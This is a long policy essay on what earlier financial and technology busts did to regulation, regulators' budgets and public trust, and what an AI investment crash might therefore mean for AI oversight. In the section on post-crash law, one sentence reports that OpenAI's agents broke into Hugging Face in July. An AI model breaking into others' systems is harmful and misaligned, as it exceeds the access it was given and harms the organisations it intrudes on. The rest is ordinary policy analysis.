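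The Federal Reserve finalized changes to its stress tests in September, voting 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for comments on the scenarios and models annually, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Banks will therefore be able to object to the scenarios and models before they are tested. There is a fair case for making the tests more predictable, but banks won't know the details of a real crisis in advance. The House Financial Services Committee's *Main Street Capital Access Act* contains further provisions on stress tests and on "tailoring" the stricter rules for big banks.

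The consumer bureau that Elizabeth Warren proposed has come closest to disappearing. The Trump administration tried to dismiss up to 90% of its staff and later proposed dismissing about two-thirds. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported that on 19 June an appeals court refused to let the new plan take effect immediately. Courts can protect the bureau because Congress hasn't abolished it, but they can't make its leaders bring cases.

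The changes are a partial retreat, since banks still have to hold far more capital than they did in 2007, and the Congressional Research Service measured the cuts relative to the rules of November 2025. Regulators are lowering banks' capital requirements while AI companies and their landlords are borrowing at a record pace, which is the pattern Dagher found before most of the crashes he studied. If an AI crash spread to the banks, they might enter it with a little less capital than they have now.

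### Online privacy after the dot-com bust

None of these financial laws dealt with how the industry's products affected people outside finance. The closest American precedent for AI is probably online privacy. An agency asked for a privacy law near the start of a technology bust, and its next chairman set the idea aside.

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a survey of commercial websites. Under four principles the FTC had set, sites were supposed to tell visitors what data they collected, give them a choice about its use, let them see it and keep it secure. In a random sample of sites that collected personal data, only a fifth at least partly followed all four. The FTC had spent several years encouraging the industry to regulate itself, but it now voted three to two to ask Congress to legislate, with the Democratic commissioners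 in the majority.

Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice to chair the FTC, took over in June 2001. That October he said it was too soon to write a workable privacy law. The FTC would instead enforce existing laws, and he promised to increase its privacy resources by half. Congress passed no general online privacy law in the next two decades.

The bust is the weakest of the three explanations for this reversal. The Nasdaq was already about a third below its March peak when the FTC asked for its law, so falling share prices hadn't deterred the commissioners. The change of government is a much better explanation. Republican commissioners had opposed the request in 2000, and the FTC moved close to their position once a Republican president had named the chairman.

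Muris spoke only three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress was drafting the Patriot Act to give investigators more access to personal data. The attacks must have made privacy harder to promote, but they can't have ended the effort, since a Senate committee approved an online privacy bill in May 2002. The full Senate never voted on it. By then the bust may have hurt the cause after all, because opponents could say that a new law would add costs to an industry already in trouble. AI companies could make the same argument after a crash, and it would probably be more effective against a rule that most voters didn't connect with their losses.

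The dot-com bust produced one privacy rule. Toysmart, an online toy shop, closed in 2000 and offered its customer list for sale, although it had promised never to share the data. The FTC sued, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid to have the list destroyed. In 2005 Congress changed bankruptcy law so that a court must bring in an independent adviser before a bankrupt company sells personal data against its own privacy policy.

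The rule was narrow, but it dealt with a danger that insolvency had created. A bankrupt AI developer would raise a more serious version of the same problem, because its creditors might want to sell a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to the highest bidder. Congress could require a security review of such a sale without settling broader arguments about AI.

### Crypto after 2022

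In crypto, the most recent technology bust, the reversal took less than three years. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a digital token whose makers promised it would always be worth a dollar, lost nearly all its value. In November FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt after using its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest political donors in the United States, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

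Enforcement rose at once. The SEC brought 46 crypto cases in 2023, up from 30 the year before, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research. That June, the SEC sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase on consecutive days. Congress held hearings but passed no law to regulate the industry, so the whole response rested on the SEC's interpretation of old securities laws. A new chairman could change that interpretation without anyone else's approval.

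The companies that survived had a strong reason to go into politics. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main funders of Fairshake, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates). Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. About $40 million went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized the industry. The advertisements were mostly about other subjects, and Brown lost.

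In 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance. In July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. Regulators' plans for 2026 include drawing digital assets further into the banking system, according to *10 Key Focus Areas for US Bank Regulators*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Election spending wasn't the only cause. Before the election, Bitcoin had recovered to several times its 2022 low and Trump had backed the industry, and Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. But two features of the episode suggest that a crash might not weaken AI companies politically. The bust removed the industry's most generous donor, but others replaced him within one election cycle. The wave of enforcement also gave the surviving companies a reason to fight back.

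Policy didn't simply go back to where it had been, either. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins, which TerraUSD's makers had not done. This rule addressed one cause of the losses, but it came three years late and in a form that the industry supported.

### The AI industry's election money

AI companies and investors have already begun spending on elections, before any crash. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, and one of its leaders came from the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want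 more AI safeguards.

By early 2026, AI companies and investors had raised or committed more for the 2026 midterms than Fairshake spent in 2024, although some of that money had not yet been spent. The money had limited success at first. In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. New York's governor signed the act a month later, after weakening it. In the midterms, candidates who had promised to restrict AI won enough seats to unsettle the market.

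Few voters follow stablecoin rules or exchange lawsuits, so crypto companies could spend heavily without provoking much opposition. AI companies are arguing about things people have noticed, such as electricity bills and jobs, and one leading developer is funding the other side.

A crash would affect this spending unevenly. A super PAC keeps the money it has already received, no matter how far its donors' shares fall. Venture capital firms and Meta could go on giving for years. Anthropic might have to stop, and then nearly all the industry's money would support lighter rules.

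### What a post-crash AI law would cover

Most post-crash laws deal with whatever lost people money. Congress separated banking from the securities business after 1929, regulated auditors after Enron, and tightened the rules for mortgages and big banks after 2008. If hidden debt and empty data centres caused the losses in an AI crash, even a good law addressing them could do nothing about a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

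After a crash, legislators address what they believe caused the losses. The economic historian Eugene White later found that banks with securities businesses had failed less often than others in the early 1930s, so Glass-Steagall may have targeted the wrong cause. Coffee concedes that the trading barred by the Volcker Rule didn't cause the 2008 crash, but he defends the rule because crashes always start somewhere nobody was watching. Advocates of governing AI might therefore have some chance of passing rules after a crash even if poor AI governance didn't cause it, especially if a developer had cut its safety testing to save money before it failed.

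Congress also attaches unrelated measures to big bills. Dodd-Frank, for example, requires companies to report whether their products use minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The requirement was unrelated to mortgages, but it had determined sponsors and the bill was going to pass. Congress could add a requirement to test advanced AI models to a big bill in the same way.

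The minerals section was later weakened. Business groups sued, an appeals court struck down part of the SEC's rule in 2014, and in 2017 the SEC's staff said they wouldn't press companies to carry out the rule's most demanding checks. Few voters knew the rule existed, so few would have noticed these changes.

Deposit insurance, which Congress also created in 1933, has lasted because tens of millions of people would notice if it were repealed. Few rules on dangerous AI capabilities could have that much public support, but legislators can choose designs that are easier to defend. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days is simple, and a journalist can tell when a company has broken it. If legislators instead tell an agency to write suitable rules at some later date, it may never write them, as happened with the section on bonuses.

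The inference from finance would fail if AI itself caused the crash. If an AI agent shut down a payment system and investors then pulled their money out of every AI developer, the dangerous capability would have caused the losses, and Congress could hardly pass a law about one without the other. The 2026 falls did not happen this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Nasdaq went on to set a record in October.

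Opponents of AI rules could also use a post-crash bill to override state AI laws, which Leading the Future already wants. Banks and cloud companies might accept tighter limits on debt in return for such a clause, and legislators in a hurry to protect savers might see it as a minor concession. California, New York and Illinois would then lose the rules they passed during the boom, and Congress would have to write replacements while its attention was on the bond market.

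## What downturns do to regulators' money and staff

An AI law that survived a crash would still need staff to enforce it. Legislators can cut the funding for those staff without changing the law, and after a crash they have more reason to. Similarly, Britain set up a railway regulator in the 1840s, at the end of a boom in railway shares, and abolished it five years later.

### The Railway Commissioners, 1846 to 1851

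Railway shares peaked in 1845, but in 1846 Parliament still authorised 4,538 miles of new line, according to Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*. That was nearly twice the length of all the railways open at the start of the year. A small department of the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, supervised the railway companies. In August 1846, with only 66 members present, the House of Commons agreed to replace it with an independent body, the Commissioners of Railways.

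Ministers intended to give the Commissioners wider powers in a second law. The Commissioners' president, Edward Strutt, introduced the bill in 1847 but withdrew it after railway companies and landowners opposed it. The Commissioners were left with the Board of Trade's old duties and a much larger staff. Strutt then lost his seat in Parliament because his election agents had bribed voters, and he resigned.

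George Bankes, a Dorset MP, wanted to save money on railway supervision. He complained in Parliament in the spring of 1848 that it had cost about £3,300 a year under the Board of Trade and £17,000 in the Commissioners' first accounts, which covered more than a year (Hansard). George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman in the country, agreed that "one man of common sense could do all the work". William Gladstone, a former head of the Board of Trade, argued more convincingly that Parliament had created a body to exercise new controls before deciding what they would be, and had then refused to grant them.

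The House set that motion aside, and about six weeks later Bankes moved to repeal the Commissioners' founding act. The debate, also in Hansard, shows how an underused regulator looks to people who want to cut spending. Gladstone mocked the Commissioners' first report for giving half a page to whether a railway could charge a soldier for his surveying instruments as if they weighed a quarter of a ton. He thought officials without enough to do had gone looking for work.

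Henry Labouchere, who ran the Board of Trade, replied that the Commissioners had far more track to inspect than their predecessors. They also investigated accidents and had dealt with 126 requests from companies for more time to build. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, warned that poorly paid officials wouldn't stay. One capable officer, Captain Codrington, had already left for a railway company that paid him more than three times as much.

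The motion failed by 73 votes to 62. Hudson, two other railway chairmen, and the engineers Robert Stephenson and Joseph Locke cast five of the 62 votes for repeal, so most of the support came from others.

The government cut the Commissioners anyway, and the cuts began as part of a general effort to save money. Britain had gone through a financial crisis in 1847, and ministers had just abandoned an unpopular plan to raise income tax from about 3% to 5%. Lord Lansdowne told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that the government had decided not to fill Strutt's post, which carried a salary of £2,000, in order to save money. By February 1849 Labouchere reported "considerable reductions" in the railway department, though he also denied, according to Hansard, any plan to abolish it. Parliament voted the Commissioners £7,946 for 1850, Hansard records, compared with an original estimate of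 £13,522 for 1848. Strutt's salary accounts for more than a third of that 41% fall.

The end of new railway schemes made further cuts easier to defend. At the height of the boom, much of the Board of Trade's work had been advising Parliament on rival proposals, and it produced 417 reports in 1845 alone. Demand for this advice ended, but inspectors were still needed because companies were finishing lines that Parliament had approved earlier.

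| Year | New line authorised (miles) | Line opened (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 4,538 | 606 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 803 |
| 1848 | 371 | 1,182 |
| 1849 | 16 | 869 |
| 1850 | 8 | 625 |
| 1851 | 135 | 269 |

In 1850 the government cut its railway safety staff because a boom in railway proposals had ended. It left one of the three inspectors' posts vacant and abolished the post of statistical assistant, according to British History Online. More trains were running than ever, and the railways open to the public grew by 58% between May 1848 and June 1851.

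The Commissioners' lack of powers probably did more than either cause to bring about their abolition. Strutt's bill failed in 1847, when Parliament was still approving more than a thousand miles of line, and without it nobody could explain why railways needed a separate body. A committee on public spending recommended returning the work to the Board of Trade. When an MP asked about this in 1850, Labouchere called economy "the very least part of the subject", which fits that explanation, though a minister defending a delay had reason to play down the savings. A newspaper in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition reported that in June 1851 MPs voted the Commissioners about £8,000 for another year, and that Labouchere said he was preparing a bill to reunite them with the Board.

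The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* (Irish Statute Book) transferred all the Commissioners' powers to the Board of Trade, which could keep any of their staff if the Treasury approved. The officials moved to the Board and continued to approve new lines before they opened, investigate accidents and check companies' by-laws. Britain lost the independent regulator and the prospect of stronger powers, but it kept the railway inspectorate, which survived as a distinct body into the twenty-first century.

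A scandal didn't save the Commissioners either. In 1849, a year after Hudson mocked them, shareholders' inquiries found that he had enriched himself at his companies' expense. Parliament still abolished the Commissioners, and it did not make railway companies publish accounts in a standard form until 1868, whereas Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within months of the Enron scandal.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission after 2001 and 2008

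Modern financial regulators have fared much better, because legislators blame finance for the crash and want it policed. The table draws on the SEC's *Budget History* and *Full-Time Equivalents History* (2018, since updated with later years). Staff numbers count part-time workers as fractions of a full-time job.

| Financial year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $423 million | 2,936 |
| 2003 | $716 million | 3,060 |
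| 2005 | $913 million | 3,851 |
| 2007 | $882 million | 3,465 |
| 2008 | $906 million | 3,511 |
| 2012 | $1,321 million | 3,770 |
| 2013 | $1,321 million | 4,023 |
| 2016 | $1,605 million | 4,554 |

The SEC's budget more than doubled in four years after the dot-com bust, but its staff grew slowly. In November 2001, weeks before Enron collapsed, Congress gave the SEC $437 million for the coming year, according to a timeline by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act authorised $776 million in July 2002, but an authorisation only permits spending, and in February 2003 Congress appropriated $716 million. The SEC spent only $619 million of that. It couldn't hire accountants fast enough under civil service rules, which Congress relaxed that summer, and in 2003 it had only 124 more staff than in 2001.

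The growth reversed while share prices were rising again. The SEC lost a tenth of its staff between 2005 and 2007. According to a senator's statement in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Securities, Insurance and Investment Subcommittee of the Senate Committee*, the number of front-line investigating attorneys fell by 11.5% between 2004 and 2008, leaving the SEC with fewer investigators as it entered the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

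The pattern repeated after 2008, but more slowly. The SEC's budget rose 46% in four years, but its staff didn't exceed the 2005 level until the 2013 financial year, and by then the Dodd-Frank Act had given it many new rules to write. An agency responsible for AI might get new money after a crash but would probably wait two years or more for the extra staff.

Governments can also shrink a financial regulator without a crash. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that 871 people, about 18% of the workforce, left the SEC in the 2025 financial year. Most took incentives that the Trump administration had promoted to reduce the federal workforce. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said the people who left had taken knowledge that nobody else had. The SEC's budget had barely changed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026)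 reports that the president proposed $2.08 billion for the 2027 financial year, compared with $2.2 billion spent in 2025.

In January 2026 the SEC had about 4,000 employees, roughly as many as in 2013. If hidden data-centre debt caused an AI crash, those employees would have to investigate it, and judging by the past, additional staff would arrive after most of the evidence had become stale.

### British safety and environmental regulators after 2010

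Regulators with no connection to the crisis had a very different decade. The government elected in Britain in May 2010 wanted to close the deficit that the financial crisis had left. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects workplaces, got its budget from the same Treasury that had rescued the banks. Personnel Today's *Unions slam 35% cut to HSE budget* reported that the government's October spending review would cut the HSE's funding by 35% by 2015.

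*HSE under pressure* (2023) is a report by Prospect, the trade union for HSE's inspectors and scientists. Prospect has an interest in the findings, but it took most of its figures from official sources. The government's grant to HSE fell 45%, from £228 million in 2010 to £126 million in 2019, before recovering to £185 million in 2022. Some of the recovery paid for new duties after Brexit and the Grenfell Tower fire. Prospect estimates that, excluding that money and adjusting for inflation, funding was 43% lower in 2021–22 than in 2009–10, and that HSE's staff, on a comparable basis, shrank from 3,700 to 2,400.

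Inspectors are slow to replace. In 2013 HSE's two main field divisions had 378 qualified inspectors and 41 trainees, or about nine inspectors per trainee. By 2022 they had about 200 qualified inspectors and 113 trainees, or fewer than two per trainee, and the qualified inspectors had to train the others as well as do their own work. HSE was supposed to investigate certain serious accidents automatically. According to Prospect's *200 fold increase in cancellations of HSE investigations due to resourcing*, it cancelled two of those investigations for lack of resources in 2016–17 and 389 in 2021–22. The pandemic must explain some of the increase, since it disrupted inspections and training.

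But the crash doesn't explain all of HSE's decline. Prospect's own figures show that the number of inspectors fell from 1,651 in 2003 to 1,187 in 2010, a steeper fall than in the following twelve years. Part of that earlier fall came from the transfer of HSE's rail inspectors to another regulator in 2006, and the rest happened while the economy was growing. Austerity made an existing decline worse, and the government of the time also wanted fewer inspections on principle.

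For the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, the source of its money matters as much as the amount. Companies pay for their permits, and the agency may spend that income on checking that they comply but not on prosecuting them. Enforcement depends on a government grant, and the National Audit Office's *Environmental compliance and enforcement* (2022) found that the grant for environmental protection fell by 80% between 2010–11 and 2020–21. Income from permits and licences, meanwhile, rose from £294 million to £338 million in five years.

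By March 2022 the agency had 2,711 staff checking compliance and 294 on enforcement. Enforcement staff had increased since 2016, largely because ministers had set aside money to tackle illegal waste dumping, a popular cause. Over the decade that funding rose to £10 million a year, while funding for general enforcement, which covers factories, fisheries and sewage spills, fell from £11.6 million to £7 million. After an AI investment crash, ministers might similarly protect a regulator's team working on fake sexual images, a problem voters easily understand, and let the team testing models for dangerous capabilities shrink.

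The agency's chief executive, Sir James Bevan, told a parliamentary committee that it was prosecuting fewer water companies partly because of the shortage, according to The Ecologist's *A decade of deregulation*. Its chair wrote to ministers that it had only enough resources "to attend the most serious environmental incidents", Local Government Lawyer reported in *Environment Agency warns it does not have resources to carry out enforcement*. The shortage outlasted the austerity that caused it. The National Audit Office's *Environmental regulation* (2026) cites reviews which found that in 2025 the work of England's environmental regulators might still be determined more by a lack of resources than by risk.

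The Financial Services Authority, which supervised British banks until 2013, raised its budget by about a tenth in both 2010 and 2011. Unlike HSE, it was funded by banks and regulated the industry that politicians blamed for the crisis. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage helped, but an AI regulator might have neither after an AI investment crash.

### Who pays, and who decides

Whether taxpayers or the industry pays for a regulator is a separate choice from who sets its budget each year. The SEC, for example, costs taxpayers nothing overall, because it charges a small fee on share sales and sets the rate to match its budget. But it can spend only what Congress appropriates. If Congress cuts the SEC's budget, the fee goes down and the Treasury saves nothing.

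Fees also need careful design. Since 2012 HSE has charged companies for an inspector's time when the inspector finds a serious breach. Officials had suggested this could bring in £40 million a year from factory visits alone, but Prospect says the fee never raised close to that and replaced only a fraction of the lost grant. This kind of fee doesn't protect an agency from cuts, because an agency with fewer inspectors makes fewer visits and collects less.

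A fee based on profit has a different weakness, because companies that lose money pay nothing. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to pay for supervising them. In the first year, several large platforms paid nothing because they had reported losses, and Meta complained that profitable companies were covering those platforms' share. The same fee would raise nothing from OpenAI, which loses money. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would raise about $20 million a year from OpenAI at its third-quarter rate of sales. Revenue is steadier than profit, though it would still fall if customers left.

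In 2010, Congress tried to put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money out of politicians' reach by letting it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without a yearly vote. The bureau could request whatever its director thought reasonably necessary, up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders challenged the arrangement as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in May 2024.

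It worked for most of fourteen years. Republicans in Congress who wanted to cut the bureau needed a new law, which President Obama would have vetoed. In July 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and they lowered the cap to 6.5% in a large tax and spending law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The most the bureau could draw each year fell from about $820 million to about $450 million.

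The bureau's own leaders had already found a simpler way to deprive it of money. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau had enough in reserve and needed no money for the next quarter. Later that year government lawyers argued that the bureau couldn't legally draw any money, because the law refers to the Federal Reserve's earnings and the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and the bureau asked for $145 million in January 2026.

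So protected funding shields a regulator from yearly budget negotiations and legislative deadlock, but not from a united government or a director who doesn't want the money. None of this followed a crash. Congress halved the bureau's funding cap while share prices were near record highs, which suggests that AI regulators should worry about elections at least as much as markets.

### How the AI bodies are funded

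The main bodies that oversee advanced AI are small, and most depend on general public budgets.

| Body | Money and staff | Source | When politicians could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Budget of the science ministry | Next spending review, or an emergency budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for 2026, a few dozen staff at most | Yearly appropriation | Every year |
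| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start with, about 125 staff in 2025 | The EU's seven-year budget | From 2028 |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | No separate AI agency | State budget | Every year |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | New, still hiring | Charges on companies | Least exposed to tax receipts |

The American centre is the most vulnerable. Congress sets its budget each year, no law of its own guarantees its existence, and the budget is tiny. In the third quarter of 2026, the four biggest spenders on data centres went through $10 million every six or seven minutes. Legislators looking for billions in savings might overlook a budget that small, but the Railway Commissioners cost only about one five-thousandth of British government spending, and MPs still debated them repeatedly in 1848. Closing a small agency saves little,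 but a small agency also has few people to defend it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed for the next few years. In 2025 the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29, so a sector crash in 2027 would not automatically reopen them, though an economy-wide crash might. The government that took office in May 2010 cut £6 billion from that year's budgets within weeks, without waiting for its October spending review. The institute is part of a ministry and no law protects it, so ministers could shrink it quietly.

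A crash could even make the institute stronger if its budget held. The institute competes for researchers with companies that can pay several times as much, just as the railway companies outbid the government for Captain Codrington. After a crash its £66 million would go further, because fewer companies would be hiring and renting chips would cost less. Regulators on yearly budgets probably couldn't benefit in this way, since governments short of money usually freeze hiring just when good people become available.

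The EU's AI Office gets its money from a budget that runs to the end of 2027. Unlike the EU's rules for online platforms, the AI Act gives the Commission no power to charge developers for supervision. Member states are already negotiating the next budget, for 2028 to 2034. If a crash came during those talks in 2027, governments with falling tax receipts would want to pay less into the EU budget, and whatever they agreed for the AI Office could last seven years. A settlement reached before the crash would protect the office for just as long.

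New York's AI office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. The law as amended in 2026 provides for similar charges on large frontier developers. The office should therefore depend much less on state tax receipts than California's enforcers do.

New York's arrangement is weak because so few companies would pay. Suppose five developers shared a $5 million bill equally. If two of them failed or merged with others, the remaining three would each pay $1.67 million instead of $1 million. They could easily afford the increase, but they would have a new reason to complain, and a company paying a third of its regulator's costs might expect the regulator to listen to it. HSE and the Environment Agency, by contrast, can spread their charges over thousands of sites.

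### A worked example: California

California's tax revenue depends on technology shares more directly than any other American state's. Big technology companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which the state taxes as income at their value on the day the employee receives them. If the share price halves, the tax on that pay also halves, almost at once. State analysts estimated in 2025 that share-based pay at a handful of large technology companies produced about a tenth of the state's income tax withholding. California also taxes capital gains as ordinary income, so its revenue depends on the profits investors declare.

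Past stock market crashes have cut California's tax revenue sharply. Between 2000 and 2002, the capital gains that Californians declared fell by about 70%. The state's income tax receipts fell by 26%, from $44.6 billion in the 2000–01 financial year to $33 billion the year after, and by about a fifth in 2008–09. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's non-partisan budget adviser, warned in early 2026 that a stock market downturn could reduce income tax receipts by tens of billions of dollars.

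A rough calculation shows how the losses could reach that size. It uses round numbers close to recent levels and the 35.5% by which chip shares had fallen from their June record at the end of November 2026:

- Employers withhold $100 billion of income tax a year, of which $10 billion comes from share-based pay at the big technology companies. If their shares fell 35%, the state would lose $3.5 billion.
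- Capital gains bring in another $20 billion. If declared gains fell 70%, as they did after 2000, the state would lose $14 billion.

The estimated loss totals $17.5 billion, or about 8% of a general budget of around $225 billion. This probably overstates the loss from a fall confined to AI shares, because the dot-com bust pulled down the whole market for more than two years. But it leaves out the effects of lost jobs and smaller profits. If all income tax receipts, which total $130 billion, fell by 26%, as in 2001–02, the state would lose about $34 billion. California's main rainy-day fund held somewhat more than $10 billion in 2026, after the state withdrew about $12 billion over the previous two years, during the boom.

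Suppose that ten people in the Attorney General's office and the Office of Emergency Services work on frontier AI, at a cost of $250,000 each. Closing the whole operation would save $2.5 million, about one seven-thousandth of the gap, which is too little to be a reason for closing it. An 8% cut to every budget would take away less than one of the ten jobs.

A hiring freeze would do much more damage. California's governor imposed one in October 2001, and it is the natural first step for a state short of cash. If 15% of the team left each year and the state replaced nobody, a team of ten would shrink to 8.5 after one year and about 7.2 after two. In 2009 California also made most state employees take three unpaid days off a month, about a seventh of their working time. If it did that again, the 7.2 people would do the work of about 6.2. The team would have lost nearly 40% of its capacity during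 a budget crisis that called for savings of 8%.

Averages are also misleading for a team this small. If the first two people to leave were the only ones who could tell whether a developer's test results made sense, the rest could still log incident reports but not challenge them. HSE's experience suggests that training replacements would take the remaining experts away from their own work for years.

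A sector crash could weaken enforcement in California even if it barely affected most other states, because California's budget is so exposed to technology shares. Exempting the team from hiring freezes would cost the state almost nothing, and letting it carry over unspent money would allow it to hire laid-off engineers during a downturn. Charging developers as New York does would go further, but it would need a new law, which would be easier to pass while the companies still had money.

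## Public trust, blame and attention after a crash

Politicians are more likely to protect a small AI team from a hiring freeze, or vote for a new AI law, if they think voters care about AI. An AI investment crash could change what voters care about, whom they trust and which parties they support. Researchers have studied these changes after earlier downturns, most thoroughly after 2008.

### Trust in companies and governments

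In *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle* (2011), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that Americans' confidence in banks, business and government tended to fall when unemployment rose, based on polls going back to the 1970s. Across countries after 2008, confidence fell most where unemployment grew most, particularly confidence in government and finance. The pattern was the same across American states, but much weaker.

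The result for states may be weaker because people in a state with many layoffs read much the same national news as everyone else. If national news drives trust, local layoffs have little additional effect, and a crash that mostly eliminated jobs around San Francisco and Seattle might hardly change how much Americans trust anyone.

People also lose trust selectively. In Gallup's annual survey of Americans, the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41% in June 2007 to 22% in June 2009, while the share for big business fell only from 18% to 16%. Confidence in the presidency roughly doubled between 2008 and 2009, when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. A new leader can evidently restore trust in part of the government even in a deep recession.

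The damage to governments was worse in Europe. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, Algan, Guriev, Papaioannou and colleagues (2017) compared regions across 26 countries before and after the crisis. Where unemployment rose more, trust in national parliaments and European institutions fell further, and each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about one more percentage point of the vote for populist parties. People's trust in one another barely changed. Bad local politics could have caused both the unemployment and the distrust, so the researchers isolated the job losses that came from a region's earlier dependence on construction, and they still found the link.

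People who distrust government may still support AI regulators. Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and colleagues (2010) found in *Regulation and Distrust* that people in low-trust countries want more regulation even though they know their officials are corrupt. They also distrust businesses, and would rather have a bad regulator than none. If Americans reacted this way to an AI crash, they might support a simple ban more readily than a law that gave an agency wide discretion, because a ban leaves less to officials' judgement. Most proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely heavily on officials' judgement.

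### Elections after banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 national elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 to compare elections after financial crises with elections after ordinary recessions. In the five years after a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average (for example, from 10% to 13%). Far-left parties made no comparable gains.

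Since the Second World War, crises have also made governing harder. In the years after a crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote was about 4.4 percentage points lower, one more party entered parliament on average, and street protests increased. Most of these effects faded after about five years and had almost disappeared within ten.

Funke and colleagues found little or no political change after normal recessions, and in very deep recessions without a banking crisis voters tended to rally behind the government. They suggest, without having tested it, that voters excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a war but not one they blame on bad policy, recklessness and favouritism. However, by the fifth year after a deep post-war recession without a banking crisis, far-right parties had gained nearly as much as after a financial crisis, though that estimate is very imprecise.

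Funke and colleagues included only financial crises that spread through a country's banks and deliberately left out stock market crashes, so a fall in AI shares alone wouldn't count. Their results therefore lend some support to Leicht's prediction that a crash would strengthen populists, but only if the losses reached the banks.

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) examines whether governments weakened by a banking crisis pass fewer reforms. Across 70 countries, governing coalitions' share of the vote fell by more than six percentage points after a banking crisis, from an average of 56%, and the opposition's share rose by eight. In the United States, the share of people who called themselves economic conservatives rose from 40% in 2007 to 46% in 2012, while the share who called themselves liberals rose from 18% to 20%, leaving fewer in the middle.

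Their evidence on reform is much weaker, as they acknowledge. They tracked seven kinds of financial policy, such as bank supervision and controls on lending, and scored how liberal each was from 0 to 1. Policies changed more often after crises, but typically by less than 0.1. By comparison, adopting Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, would have moved the supervision score by about 0.33. Countries with weaker governments seemed less likely to make large reforms, but such reforms happened in only about 4% of years, so the estimates are very uncertain.

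These averages are hard to reconcile with Dagher's ten crashes, most of which led to substantial laws. Dagher chose spectacular cases, which explains some of the difference, and timing may explain more of it. Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010. Republicans won the House that November, and the deadlock that Mian and colleagues describe followed. After an economy-wide crash, legislators who want an AI law may have only until the next election to pass it.

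A sector crash would put less pressure on Congress than a broader one, but might also divide it less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the Senate 99–0 and the House 423–3 in 2002, although Republicans held the House and the White House and Democrats held the Senate. Government will be divided again from January 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. A federal AI law after a crash in 2027 or 2028 would probably need both parties to be angry at the same companies, as they were at Enron and WorldCom.

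### Whether hardship crowds out long-term risks

Voters might agree that advanced AI is dangerous but lose interest in it while they are worried about their jobs. Climate change is the closest test, because it is also a gradual danger that people know about mainly from experts. Public concern about it fell during the 2008 recession, and Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming dropped from 41% in 2007 to 25% in 2011.

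Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found that when an American state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment also became less likely to think that warming was happening. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reached a similar conclusion in *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012), using more than thirty years of American polls along with European ones. They argued that partisanship, media coverage and the weather could not explain such a sudden drop in concern, and predicted that concern would recover once employment did.

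Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist, and Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's research on climate opinion, disagreed. They surveyed the same 1,043 people in October 2008 and again in 2011. They asked how badly the recession had hurt each person and added data on local employment and house prices. People who suffered more did not lose more of their belief in climate change, and they were no more likely to drop it as a priority. Instead, people tended to become more sceptical if their own member of Congress had begun voting against environmental bills, according to NCEL's *Policy Update*, a bulletin for state legislators who work on the environment.

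| Research | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Kotchen | States with more and less unemployment | Political changes that happened in the same states |
| Scruggs and Benegal | Whole countries over decades | Other national events in the same years |
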